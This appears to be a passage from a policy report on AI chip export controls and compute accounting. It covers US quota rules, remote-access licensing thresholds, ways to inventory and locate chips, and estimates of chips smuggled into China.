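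A separate manufacturing exemption covered countries that assemble servers for export. Private companies could import chips to build or store equipment without using the country's quota, provided they didn't use the chips to train AI. The exporter had to keep a record of chips entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months. Gaps that long between updates could delay the detection of a missing shipment.

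### How the fixed quota ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, although ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* treated it as already rescinded.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission wasn't yet final enough to review, but that the decision not to enforce the quotas counted as a rule.

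A draft replacement from early 2026 would have based licensing on the size of each installation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 processors would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept inspections by American officials. An organization installing 200,000 or more in one country would have had to obtain assurances from its government and invest in American AI infrastructure. 200,000 GB300s total 12 billion TPP, about 15 times the old country quota. The department withdrew the draft in March.

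On November 19, 2026, the Bureau issued its rule on remote access, which formally removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The November rule sets no country quotas, but it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA notes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Because nobody enforced the Diffusion Rule, there is no record of how its quotas would have worked.

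### A ceiling tied to American purchases

The 50 percent limit is one of the conditions for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule on exports to China and Macau. For "the same advanced computing commodities", the rule compares the TPP exported to China and Macau with the TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there (Federal Register, 2026).

The ratio therefore applies to each product separately. The preamble describes the limit as 50 percent "of that product". The regulation itself refers more loosely to exports of "advanced-node integrated circuits", but the start of that sentence limits it to the chips in the license application. The application identifies a product by the specifications the exporter has to report.

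China's ceiling, set at half of American sales, depends on whether the ratio applies to each product or to all products together. Suppose American customers have bought one million H200s and two million GB300 processors (both figures are invented). The per-product rule would let China buy 500,000 H200s. Counting all products together would raise the ceiling to the equivalent of 4.3 million H200s. Under the per-product rule, a chip made only for the Chinese market would have a ceiling of zero because it has no American sales.

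American purchases count from the product's first commercial shipment up to the date of the license application. For any one product:

room for new exports = 50% × American purchases since launch − exports to China and Macau so far

The next table uses invented figures, in thousands of chips of one model.

| | First application | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American purchases since launch | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,420 |
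| Ceiling for China and Macau | 500 | 700 | 710 |
| Already exported | 0 | 500 | 700 |
| Room for new exports | 500 | 200 | 10 |

At the first application, the exporter can export up to half as many chips as were sold in America before the rule existed. During the next year, every two chips sold in America allow one more export, which gives a maker some reason to offer American customers a discount. In the last column, American customers have moved on to a newer model and the ceiling has almost stopped rising. It never falls, because the formula doesn't deduct chips that American owners scrap or resell.

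China could make at most a third of the combined Chinese and American purchases of that model. But the ceiling applies to each eligible model separately, so China could buy half as many H100s as American buyers do, plus half as many H200s and half as many of AMD's MI325X, subject to the other conditions.

To show that it meets the ratio, the exporter must report how many units it has shipped to American customers and certify that exports will stay within the limit. The Bureau has committed to checking these certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The laboratory that samples each shipment checks the chips' specifications but doesn't count sales.

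Nvidia can do this arithmetic from its own records, while a reseller would need Nvidia's figures. There is also a timing problem when several companies apply at once. If there is room for 100,000 more chips and two exporters each apply to ship 80,000, both could truthfully certify that their order fits. Only the Bureau could see that the two orders together don't fit, and the regulation doesn't explain how it would divide the remaining 100,000.

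Another condition may restrict exports before the 50 percent limit does. An exporter can't fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. A backlog of American orders at Nvidia could therefore stop its exports to China altogether, even if they were well below the limit.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An application to send the same chip to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. If the Bureau approved that application, the chip would not count toward the ratio.

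### What reached China

Exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China began slowly. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, James reported the first approved deliveries to the mainland.

By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Small additional quantities had arrived through intermediaries. The same story reports that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. These represent 9.5 billion TPP, 12 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country over three years.

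Nvidia's reported sales suggest a volume below 600,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* quotes Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, as saying that sales of licensed Hopper products to China were $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200, and Financial Express cautions that the figure may cover other models. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion.

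Kessler's testimony makes large shipments before July unlikely, so earlier sales probably don't explain the difference. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned much of the Hong Kong stock, or the sources may have been wrong about its size. For now, the safest estimate is that tens of thousands of chips are on the mainland.

These numbers don't show whether exporters kept to the 50 percent limit. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so chips exported there count toward the limit even if they never reach the mainland. If all 600,000 left the United States under license, American customers must have bought at least 1.2 million H200s for the exports to comply. An outsider would need Nvidia's unit sales in the United States to check.

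An importing government can set a lower quota than the exporter's. China's reluctance to approve purchases, rather than the American ceiling, probably held shipments down. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, reportedly for up to 100,000 chips each, or a million in all. CNA cites an earlier report by The Information that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and that officials wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors.

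### Absolute and relative quotas

An absolute quota caps a country's computing power at a set amount, while a relative quota caps it at a share of another country's stock. Only the relative quota rises as that stock grows. The table compares a fixed quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents with a quota of 5 percent of the leading country's stock, using invented figures for that stock.

| Leading country's stock | Fixed quota | Fixed quota as a share of the stock | Quota of 5 percent |
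|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 2.5% | 100,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 50,000 | 1.25% | 200,000 |

An absolute quota therefore suits an agreement to limit the world's total computing power. A quota set as a share preserves a lead more directly, but it needs to cover all the computing power that matters. The 50 percent limit leaves out the newer chips that China can't buy under the rule, which account for most of the American advantage.

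An absolute quota is easier to audit and plan around than one tied to domestic sales. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau could have used its own license files to check a country's total, and it promised to publish the running totals. A buyer would have known years ahead how much its country could import. Under the 50 percent limit, auditors also need the exporter's domestic sales figures, and a buyer in Shanghai can't predict the ceiling without knowing how many H200s Americans will order.

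The relative quota adjusts without a new negotiation. The Diffusion Rule's schedule for approved national operators was meant to get the same result with fixed numbers, based on a forecast of how fast frontier clusters would grow. Those operators would have fallen further behind than the Bureau intended if growth had been faster than forecast, and could have caught up if it had been slower. The Bureau set numbers only through 2027 and planned to review them every year.

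A ratio could also help two rivals cut back together, because the importer's limit would fall when the leader reduced its own stock. The 50 percent limit can't fall this way because it is based on all American purchases since launch, a total that can't shrink. For limits to fall, the ratio would have to use working chips or each year's purchases.

### Objections to the quotas

The equal size of the country quotas drew immediate complaints. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Malta, with about half a million, each got 50,000 H100s. That is about one chip for every 28,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. The rule also split the European Union by putting 17 of its 27 members in the quota group. A European Commission spokesman said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", ABC News reported.

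The drafters called the quotas a uniform default that countries could exceed through government assurances or approved operators. Equal quotas also make more sense than critics allowed if the danger is a single cluster large enough to train a frontier model, because 50,000 chips are as dangerous in Malta as in India. But the rule also promised that countries could enjoy the economic benefits of AI, and larger populations need more chips for ordinary use. In practice, India's supply would have depended on how many operators Washington approved, leaving a large country with little control over its own allowance.

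Exporters objected to the paperwork, and the Commerce Department adopted their argument when it abandoned the rule, calling the requirements burdensome. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that companies would make only about 800 additional submissions and that each license application would take around half an hour. That estimate covered the forms but left out the cost of securing a data center to the required standard and of delaying a project while officials reviewed it. The drafters answered that the exemptions would spare small buyers and companies in the listed countries most of this work, and that a three-year schedule would make planning easier.

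Nvidia and AMD argued that quotas would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American companies for AI. However, Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule.

The drafters replied that countries could still use the most advanced American models over the internet, which the rule didn't restrict, and could train anything short of a frontier model on the chips they were allowed. This reply is more convincing to a company that wants to use AI than to a government that wants to control the computers it depends on. The threat to buy Chinese chips was also weak in 2025, because Huawei produced too few to supply many foreign customers. It will become stronger if Chinese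 production grows.

China's behavior since January 2026 complicates the objection by showing that relaxing a quota doesn't guarantee that the customer will buy. The administration defended H200 sales partly by arguing that they would keep Chinese companies tied to American technology, but Beijing restricted the imports to encourage domestic chips.

Chinese companies also looked for American products outside the ratio. CNA reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. These cards would not count toward the H200 ceiling. If we assume each card has the same TPP as an H20, the order would total 7.1 billion TPP, about as much as 450,000 H200s.

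## Counting installed chips and rented computing

Neither American quota measured the chips a country already had. A cap on installed chips has to start with an inventory of every working chip in the country, regardless of who made it or how it arrived. Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show who uses the chips, so rented computing has to be counted separately.

### Taking the opening inventory

Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter a monitoring system through declarations that countries must make when they join an agreement. For these declarations to be useful, each owner would have to list the model, serial number and address of every covered chip, including those in storage or awaiting repair. If only running chips counted, an owner could leave out 5,000 chips by unplugging them the day before the declaration.

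Officials would enter the declarations in a registry and compare them with the chipmakers' sales records. Suppose the makers sold 100,000 chips to companies in one country, and owners there declare 94,000. Officials then have 6,000 serial numbers to trace, each with the name of its first buyer. If two data centers declare the same serial number, either one declaration is false or someone moved the chip between the two counts. All owners should therefore declare their chips as of the same date and report any chips they move before inspectors finish.

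Inspectors don't need to open every server. If a site declares thousands of servers and some are missing or empty, the chance of finding at least one of these in a random sample is about:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(servers opened)

An owner might declare chips it doesn't have to cover earlier smuggling, or to claim a larger quota if quotas depend on existing stock. Opening a sample of servers can reveal this. If 1 percent of the servers are missing declared chips, opening 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in a thousand is missing chips, it takes about 3,000 to have the same chance.

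Sampling declared servers can't reveal undeclared chips. To find those, inspectors need the right to visit other sites at short notice. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would grant that right and five would protect whistleblowers.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the only one of the eight that would also move chips into monitored facilities. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside such facilities equals two ordinary eight-chip servers. At the monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would help them check what the chips were doing. If they couldn't verify a chip's use, the operator would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

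Consolidation makes counting easier because there are fewer buildings to visit. It also lets an operator cut the power to a whole site from one point. But even a university with three H100 servers would have to move them or get its own building monitored. Consolidation would also leave a country's chips gathered in a few places, ready for its government to use if it later left the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the approach technically sufficient, but they did not assess the legal and commercial obstacles or possible government objections over sovereignty.

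### How many chips outsiders can find

Epoch AI's search shows how much researchers can learn without legal powers. It traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner and identified the facilities housing about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. If Epoch AI knows the owners of all those 3 million, another 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no identified location.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

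By TPP, a million chips could equal anywhere from about 150,000 H100s (if all were H20s) to 3.8 million (if all were GB300s). The 20.2 million is also a count of chips produced, so it may include some that no longer work. An official inventory should record each chip's model and condition.

Legal powers would help a government trace more chips, but would be less useful against a buyer who used a false name or a company that bought chips lawfully and then hid them.

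### What satellites and power meters can show

When inspectors have no more paper records to check, they can look for the data centers themselves. Large data centers give off so much heat that they need distinctive cooling equipment. The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Can a satellite identify it? |
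|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square meters. Few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so one with a row of them stands out. An entire facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

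The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes largely from one researcher, Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his sample, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

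The amount of computing power that satellites might miss at a single site will also keep growing as chips improve, even if analysts get no worse at finding sites. A site's heat depends on its electricity use, and by the ratings given earlier, a GB300 processor delivers nearly twice the TPP per watt of an H100. If cooling and other equipment take the same share of the electricity, a 10 MW site could hold about 19,000 H100-equivalents in GB300s.

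Several proposed limits apply to clusters far too small for satellites to find. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and prohibit clusters above about 10,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require licenses above 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s, and prohibit clusters above about 100,000. Satellites could help enforce the prohibitions, but they would be of little use for enforcing the licensing levels or the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

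Electricity records alone don't distinguish data centers from other heavy users. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which inspectors could check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Operators could make chips harder to count by disguising the cooling equipment or putting the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

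Power readings are more useful when officials can compare them with a declaration. Malaysia's planned reports on chip imports and power use would give officials both. If a site reported 2,000 H100s but drew 10 MW, officials could ask what was using the other 8 MW. The answer might be ordinary servers or chips that arrived before reporting began. As The Vanguard USA reported it, the plan doesn't cover customers, so it would help Malaysia count the chips on its territory but not those Malaysian companies use.

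### Checking a chip's location remotely

A remote location check could show whether a registered chip is still near its declared address. The usual proposal relies on signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond and has to go both ways, so:

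maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. All of peninsular Malaysia is within that distance, but no part of China is. The check can't reliably distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates the two countries.

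The owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply. Making it appear closer would require extracting its key and putting it into another device near the server, because the owner can't make the signal travel faster. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so silence could mean that it is in storage, broken or in another country. Some chips also lack the built-in security needed to sign a reply. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether equipment outside the chip could cover every such case.

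In early December 2026, Congress was close to acting on location tracking. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet held the final votes on this one. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to."

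Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the push to a November scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, which led both parties to criticize how the administration polices chip sales to China. The bills could still fail. A year earlier, Nvidia led a White House-backed lobbying campaign that got another chip bill removed from the defense package.

A location check would not detect a rental. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are still at their registered location.

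### The American threshold for rented computing

Under the American rule of November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

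Whether a site exceeds the threshold depends on how much computing power it rents to covered companies, not on the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay below the threshold, while a site with 1,000 would exceed it by renting 800 to them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at a site. Two Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each at the same site would therefore exceed the threshold.

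A small disagreement over a chip's score can determine whether an operator exceeds the threshold. The National Law Review gives Nvidia's B300 processor a TPP of 54,000, which puts three racks of 72 processors at about 11.7 million, just under the threshold. At the score of 60,000 used earlier for the GB300 version, three racks come to almost 13 million, which is above it. An operator needs to know which score the Bureau will accept before renting out the third rack.

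The threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s all year without crossing it. At half their 16-bit peak, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 12 times the limit on training runs in the draft by Scher and colleagues. On a literal reading, a company that rented 10,000 H100s for one hour would exceed the threshold, although its chips would perform less than a six-hundredth as many operations.

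Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among their own buildings. The rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, and a digital connection is enough to link them. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, or 7,000 in all, and no operator would exceed the threshold. If the company then connected the ten sites to train one model, the Bureau could argue that they had become linked. That link would be hard to prove, because each operator would see only its own part.

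### Who counts as a Chinese user

The rule uses a headquarters test, which assigns a company to the country where it or its ultimate parent is based. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, even if all its staff work there. Data centers must also check whether people or companies in the listed places own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. The Bureau added this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the test by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

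The test also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight says the license requirement can apply when a company from another country rents the chips and trains models on them for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. This makes counting harder. Suppose a Singapore startup rents 10,000 chips to run a chatbot for 1,000 business customers, five of which are Chinese. Counting all 10,000 chips toward China's total would greatly overstate China's use, but measuring the five customers' share would require records of how much computing each request used.

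To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, an exporter must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. American officials can therefore learn about customers in Malaysia through companies that want to keep buying American chips. This works less well with an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

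The rule still applies after delivery. If a data center begins renting more than the threshold to covered companies, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, which requires a license. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to the National Law Review (2026), exporters that ship without a license must warn recipients about this requirement.

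Data centers that were already serving covered companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The applications could give the Bureau something like an initial inventory of computing rented to Chinese companies. But the deadline applies to data centers that provide "significant" computing power. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specifically define that term here, although the Bureau seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

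The rule leaves rented systems out of the count if online shops and social media companies use them only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The same chips could later run a language model instead, so someone would have to keep checking what they are used for.

The National Law Review points out that the rule also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the license requirement that would apply in Malaysia. A count of all the computing that Chinese companies use would have to include rentals both inside and outside the United States.

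### Licenses for five countries and the older 50 percent test

The November rule has a separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies whatever the chips are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the government can add others. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the Bureau's summary names only the five.

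To use the exception for companies headquartered in the United States, suppliers must file monthly reports that list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. With these reports and its own license files, the Bureau could add up most of the computing power entering each of the five countries. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, so the Bureau couldn't use them to identify a particular chip in a server.

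A 2023 American rule restricts exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau now interprets this phrase to include a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 percent of the computing power. Nvidia seems to have had a similar limit in mind in November, when it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

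The 50 percent test and the 12 million TPP threshold catch different sites, as these invented cases show.

| H100s at the site | H100s used by one Chinese company | Share of the site | TPP used, millions | Over 50 percent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40% | 633 | No | Yes |

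The last site provides the Chinese company with 67 times as much computing as the first, but passes the 50 percent test. A share of one building's capacity therefore can't measure how much computing a country uses. The absolute threshold is better for that, but it only determines who needs a license and doesn't limit the total that Chinese companies may rent.

The United States has also tried to control who can remotely use chips in China. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users and block those that American export rules prohibit.

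### Whether the Bureau has the authority

The Bureau long held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau reached this conclusion in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014.

WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given the Bureau authority for every part of the new rule. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over access to chips through cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. Critics can reasonably cite that support as a sign that the Bureau doesn't already have this power.

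The Bureau calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. Export rules already restrict shipments of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate, and the new rule formally requires a license for moving the chips rather than for selling computing time. That argument is fairly strong for new shipments, since the exporter is sending a physical product for a known use. It is weaker for chips that arrived years ago and haven't moved, because the only "transfer" is a new rental contract. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

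The Bureau maintains that the 2023 rule has always covered exports for data centers where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. An operator that applies for a license by February would reveal to the Bureau rentals that the Bureau might punish as past violations, so some operators may stay silent, leaving the count less complete. An international agreement could avoid this problem by promising not to penalize owners for chips and rentals that they declare honestly at the start.

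### One cluster, three countries

An agreement must settle which country's cap rented chips count against. For example, if a Singapore company owns 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center and rents them all to a Chinese company, the chips could be assigned to Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership, or China by use.

| Rule | Malaysia | Singapore | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory, where the chips are | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
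| Owner, where the owning company is based | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| User, where the renting company is based | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each rule gives the right total if all three countries follow it, but if they use different rules, the total can be wrong even when every country reports honestly.

| Malaysia counts by | Singapore counts by | China counts by | Chips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
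| Territory | Territory | Territory | 10,000 |
| Territory | Owner | Territory | 20,000 |
| Territory | Owner | User | 30,000 |
| User | Territory | Territory | 0 |

The last row is the most likely problem, because it gives every government the lowest possible figure. Malaysia leaves out the 10,000 H100s because its companies don't use them, and Singapore and China leave them out because the chips are in Malaysia, so they count against no country's cap.

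If the Singapore company applied to import the cluster's chips today, it would need a US license because the chips were going to Malaysia and the company isn't American. It would also need one because the Chinese customer would get 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold. Neither requirement counts the chips toward a national total, so applying both doesn't count them twice. The cluster would be counted twice if Washington turned the requirements into quotas and counted it against both Malaysia and China. The Diffusion Rule avoided one such overlap by excluding approved operators' chips from the country quotas.

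Counting chips by the country where they are installed is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can visit the data center and the count changes only when someone moves chips. The rule disadvantages countries that host data centers for others. If a Chinese company rented computing in Malaysia, the chips would use up Malaysia's quota, and the company could escape China's cap.

Counting by owner makes it easier to use company accounts and sales records, which are the best-developed public evidence. But ownership can change without any chip moving. If a Chinese company bought the Singapore firm, a rule based on ultimate parents would shift all 10,000 chips from Singapore's total to China's, while a rule based on where the owner is registered would leave them in Singapore's. Joint ventures would need a further rule, such as dividing the chips by each partner's share.

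A count by user fits Washington's purpose best but is the hardest to keep current. If the Chinese company rented all 10,000 chips for three months and nobody used them for the rest of the year, China's figure would peak at 10,000 but average 2,500. The peak matters more for how quickly the company can train a model, while the average shows how much computing it could do over the year.

An agreement could use territory for its main account and keep a second account by user, without ever adding the two together. The accounts are connected by this formula:

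computing available to a country's companies = computing installed in the country − computing rented to foreign companies + computing rented abroad

Suppose China also has 50,000 H100s at home, all used by Chinese companies, and Malaysia has no chips apart from the rented cluster. In the territorial account, Malaysia has 10,000 chips and China has 50,000. In the user account, Malaysia has none and China has 60,000. Both accounts total 60,000 because each rental is subtracted from one country and added to another. Unused chips are counted in the country where they are installed, so they remain in the total.

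As with trade between members, a matching total doesn't prove that the entries are right. If nobody reported the rental, the user account would give Malaysia 10,000 and China 50,000, which still adds up to 60,000. Officials would have to compare the data center's customer records with the rentals the Chinese company reports. If China didn't cooperate, they would have only the data center's records, where a front company could be listed as the customer.

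## Diversion and re-export

A chip is diverted when it goes to a user, place or use other than the one its owner declared or a government licensed. A front company can hide where a chip goes as well as who rents it. The best-documented diversion is from Southeast Asia to China, because American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China and prosecutors have begun to publish figures.

### Which entry goes wrong

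Many chips lawfully leave the country that first imported them, often inside servers. If both countries record the shipment, both accounts are right.

Re-export becomes diversion when the onward shipment breaks the terms of the original sale or license. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 GB300 processors in a Shanghai data center to a Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had delivered the rack lawfully in late 2025, with export permits and a contract that barred resale to restricted destinations. Malaysia's import record would have been correct, but if nobody recorded the export, its stock account still includes 72 processors that are now in China.

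In transshipment, cargo changes planes or ships in a third country on its way to the buyer. This is legal if the papers are accurate and the shipper has any permit it needs. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips that had been declared as electric components. The servers were travelling from one Asian country to another, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If chip reporting followed the Montreal Protocol's transit rule, Malaysia would report nothing for such cargo and its totals would be correct, but the sending and receiving countries would record the chips as electric components.

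When a buyer names a false end user, the chips may still arrive in the declared country. The import record is then correct, but the record of who uses the chips is wrong from the start. The count of chips in the country also becomes wrong if the chips leave without an export record.

Diversion after installation is harder to catch with paperwork, because every entry was true when the owner made it. The named customer received and installed the chips, and an inspector may have seen them running. If someone later removes them, the stock account is too high from then on.

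| Movement | Entry that becomes false |
|---|---|
| Lawful re-export, recorded by both countries | None |
| Transshipment under a false description | The sender's export and the receiver's import |
| False end user | The user account at once; exports and stock if the chips leave |
| Removal after installation | Exports and stock |

### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 13 times the former American quota for an ordinary country. It covers chips that physically entered China in violation of American export controls and excludes rented computing.

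Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

total = computing in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Estimates of total smuggling depend most on the share that investigators detect. If, for illustration, 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 600,000. A rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply less than 190,000. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's range is also unclear, because the main text puts the upper end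 at 80 percent and a footnote puts it at 60 percent.

Epoch AI's other method starts from the gray market inside China, multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ones gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the wide range shows that market evidence alone leaves the total very uncertain.

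The case method produces a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the market method about 700,000. Epoch AI gives the case method more weight, but its combined median is closer to the market figure because Epoch AI averages random draws from two skewed distributions, which raises the median and narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both methods use several of the same cases.

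The estimate also depends heavily on two cases that no court has decided. Servers from the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI counts only part of the Supermicro servers as diverted in some simulations and none of Megaspeed's missing chips in others.

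Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with later ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can offer the same batch. CNAS used this and other evidence in a model that produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the model to 2025.

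Epoch AI compares the medians, which the table gives in thousands.

| | CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136 | 169 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216 | 280 |
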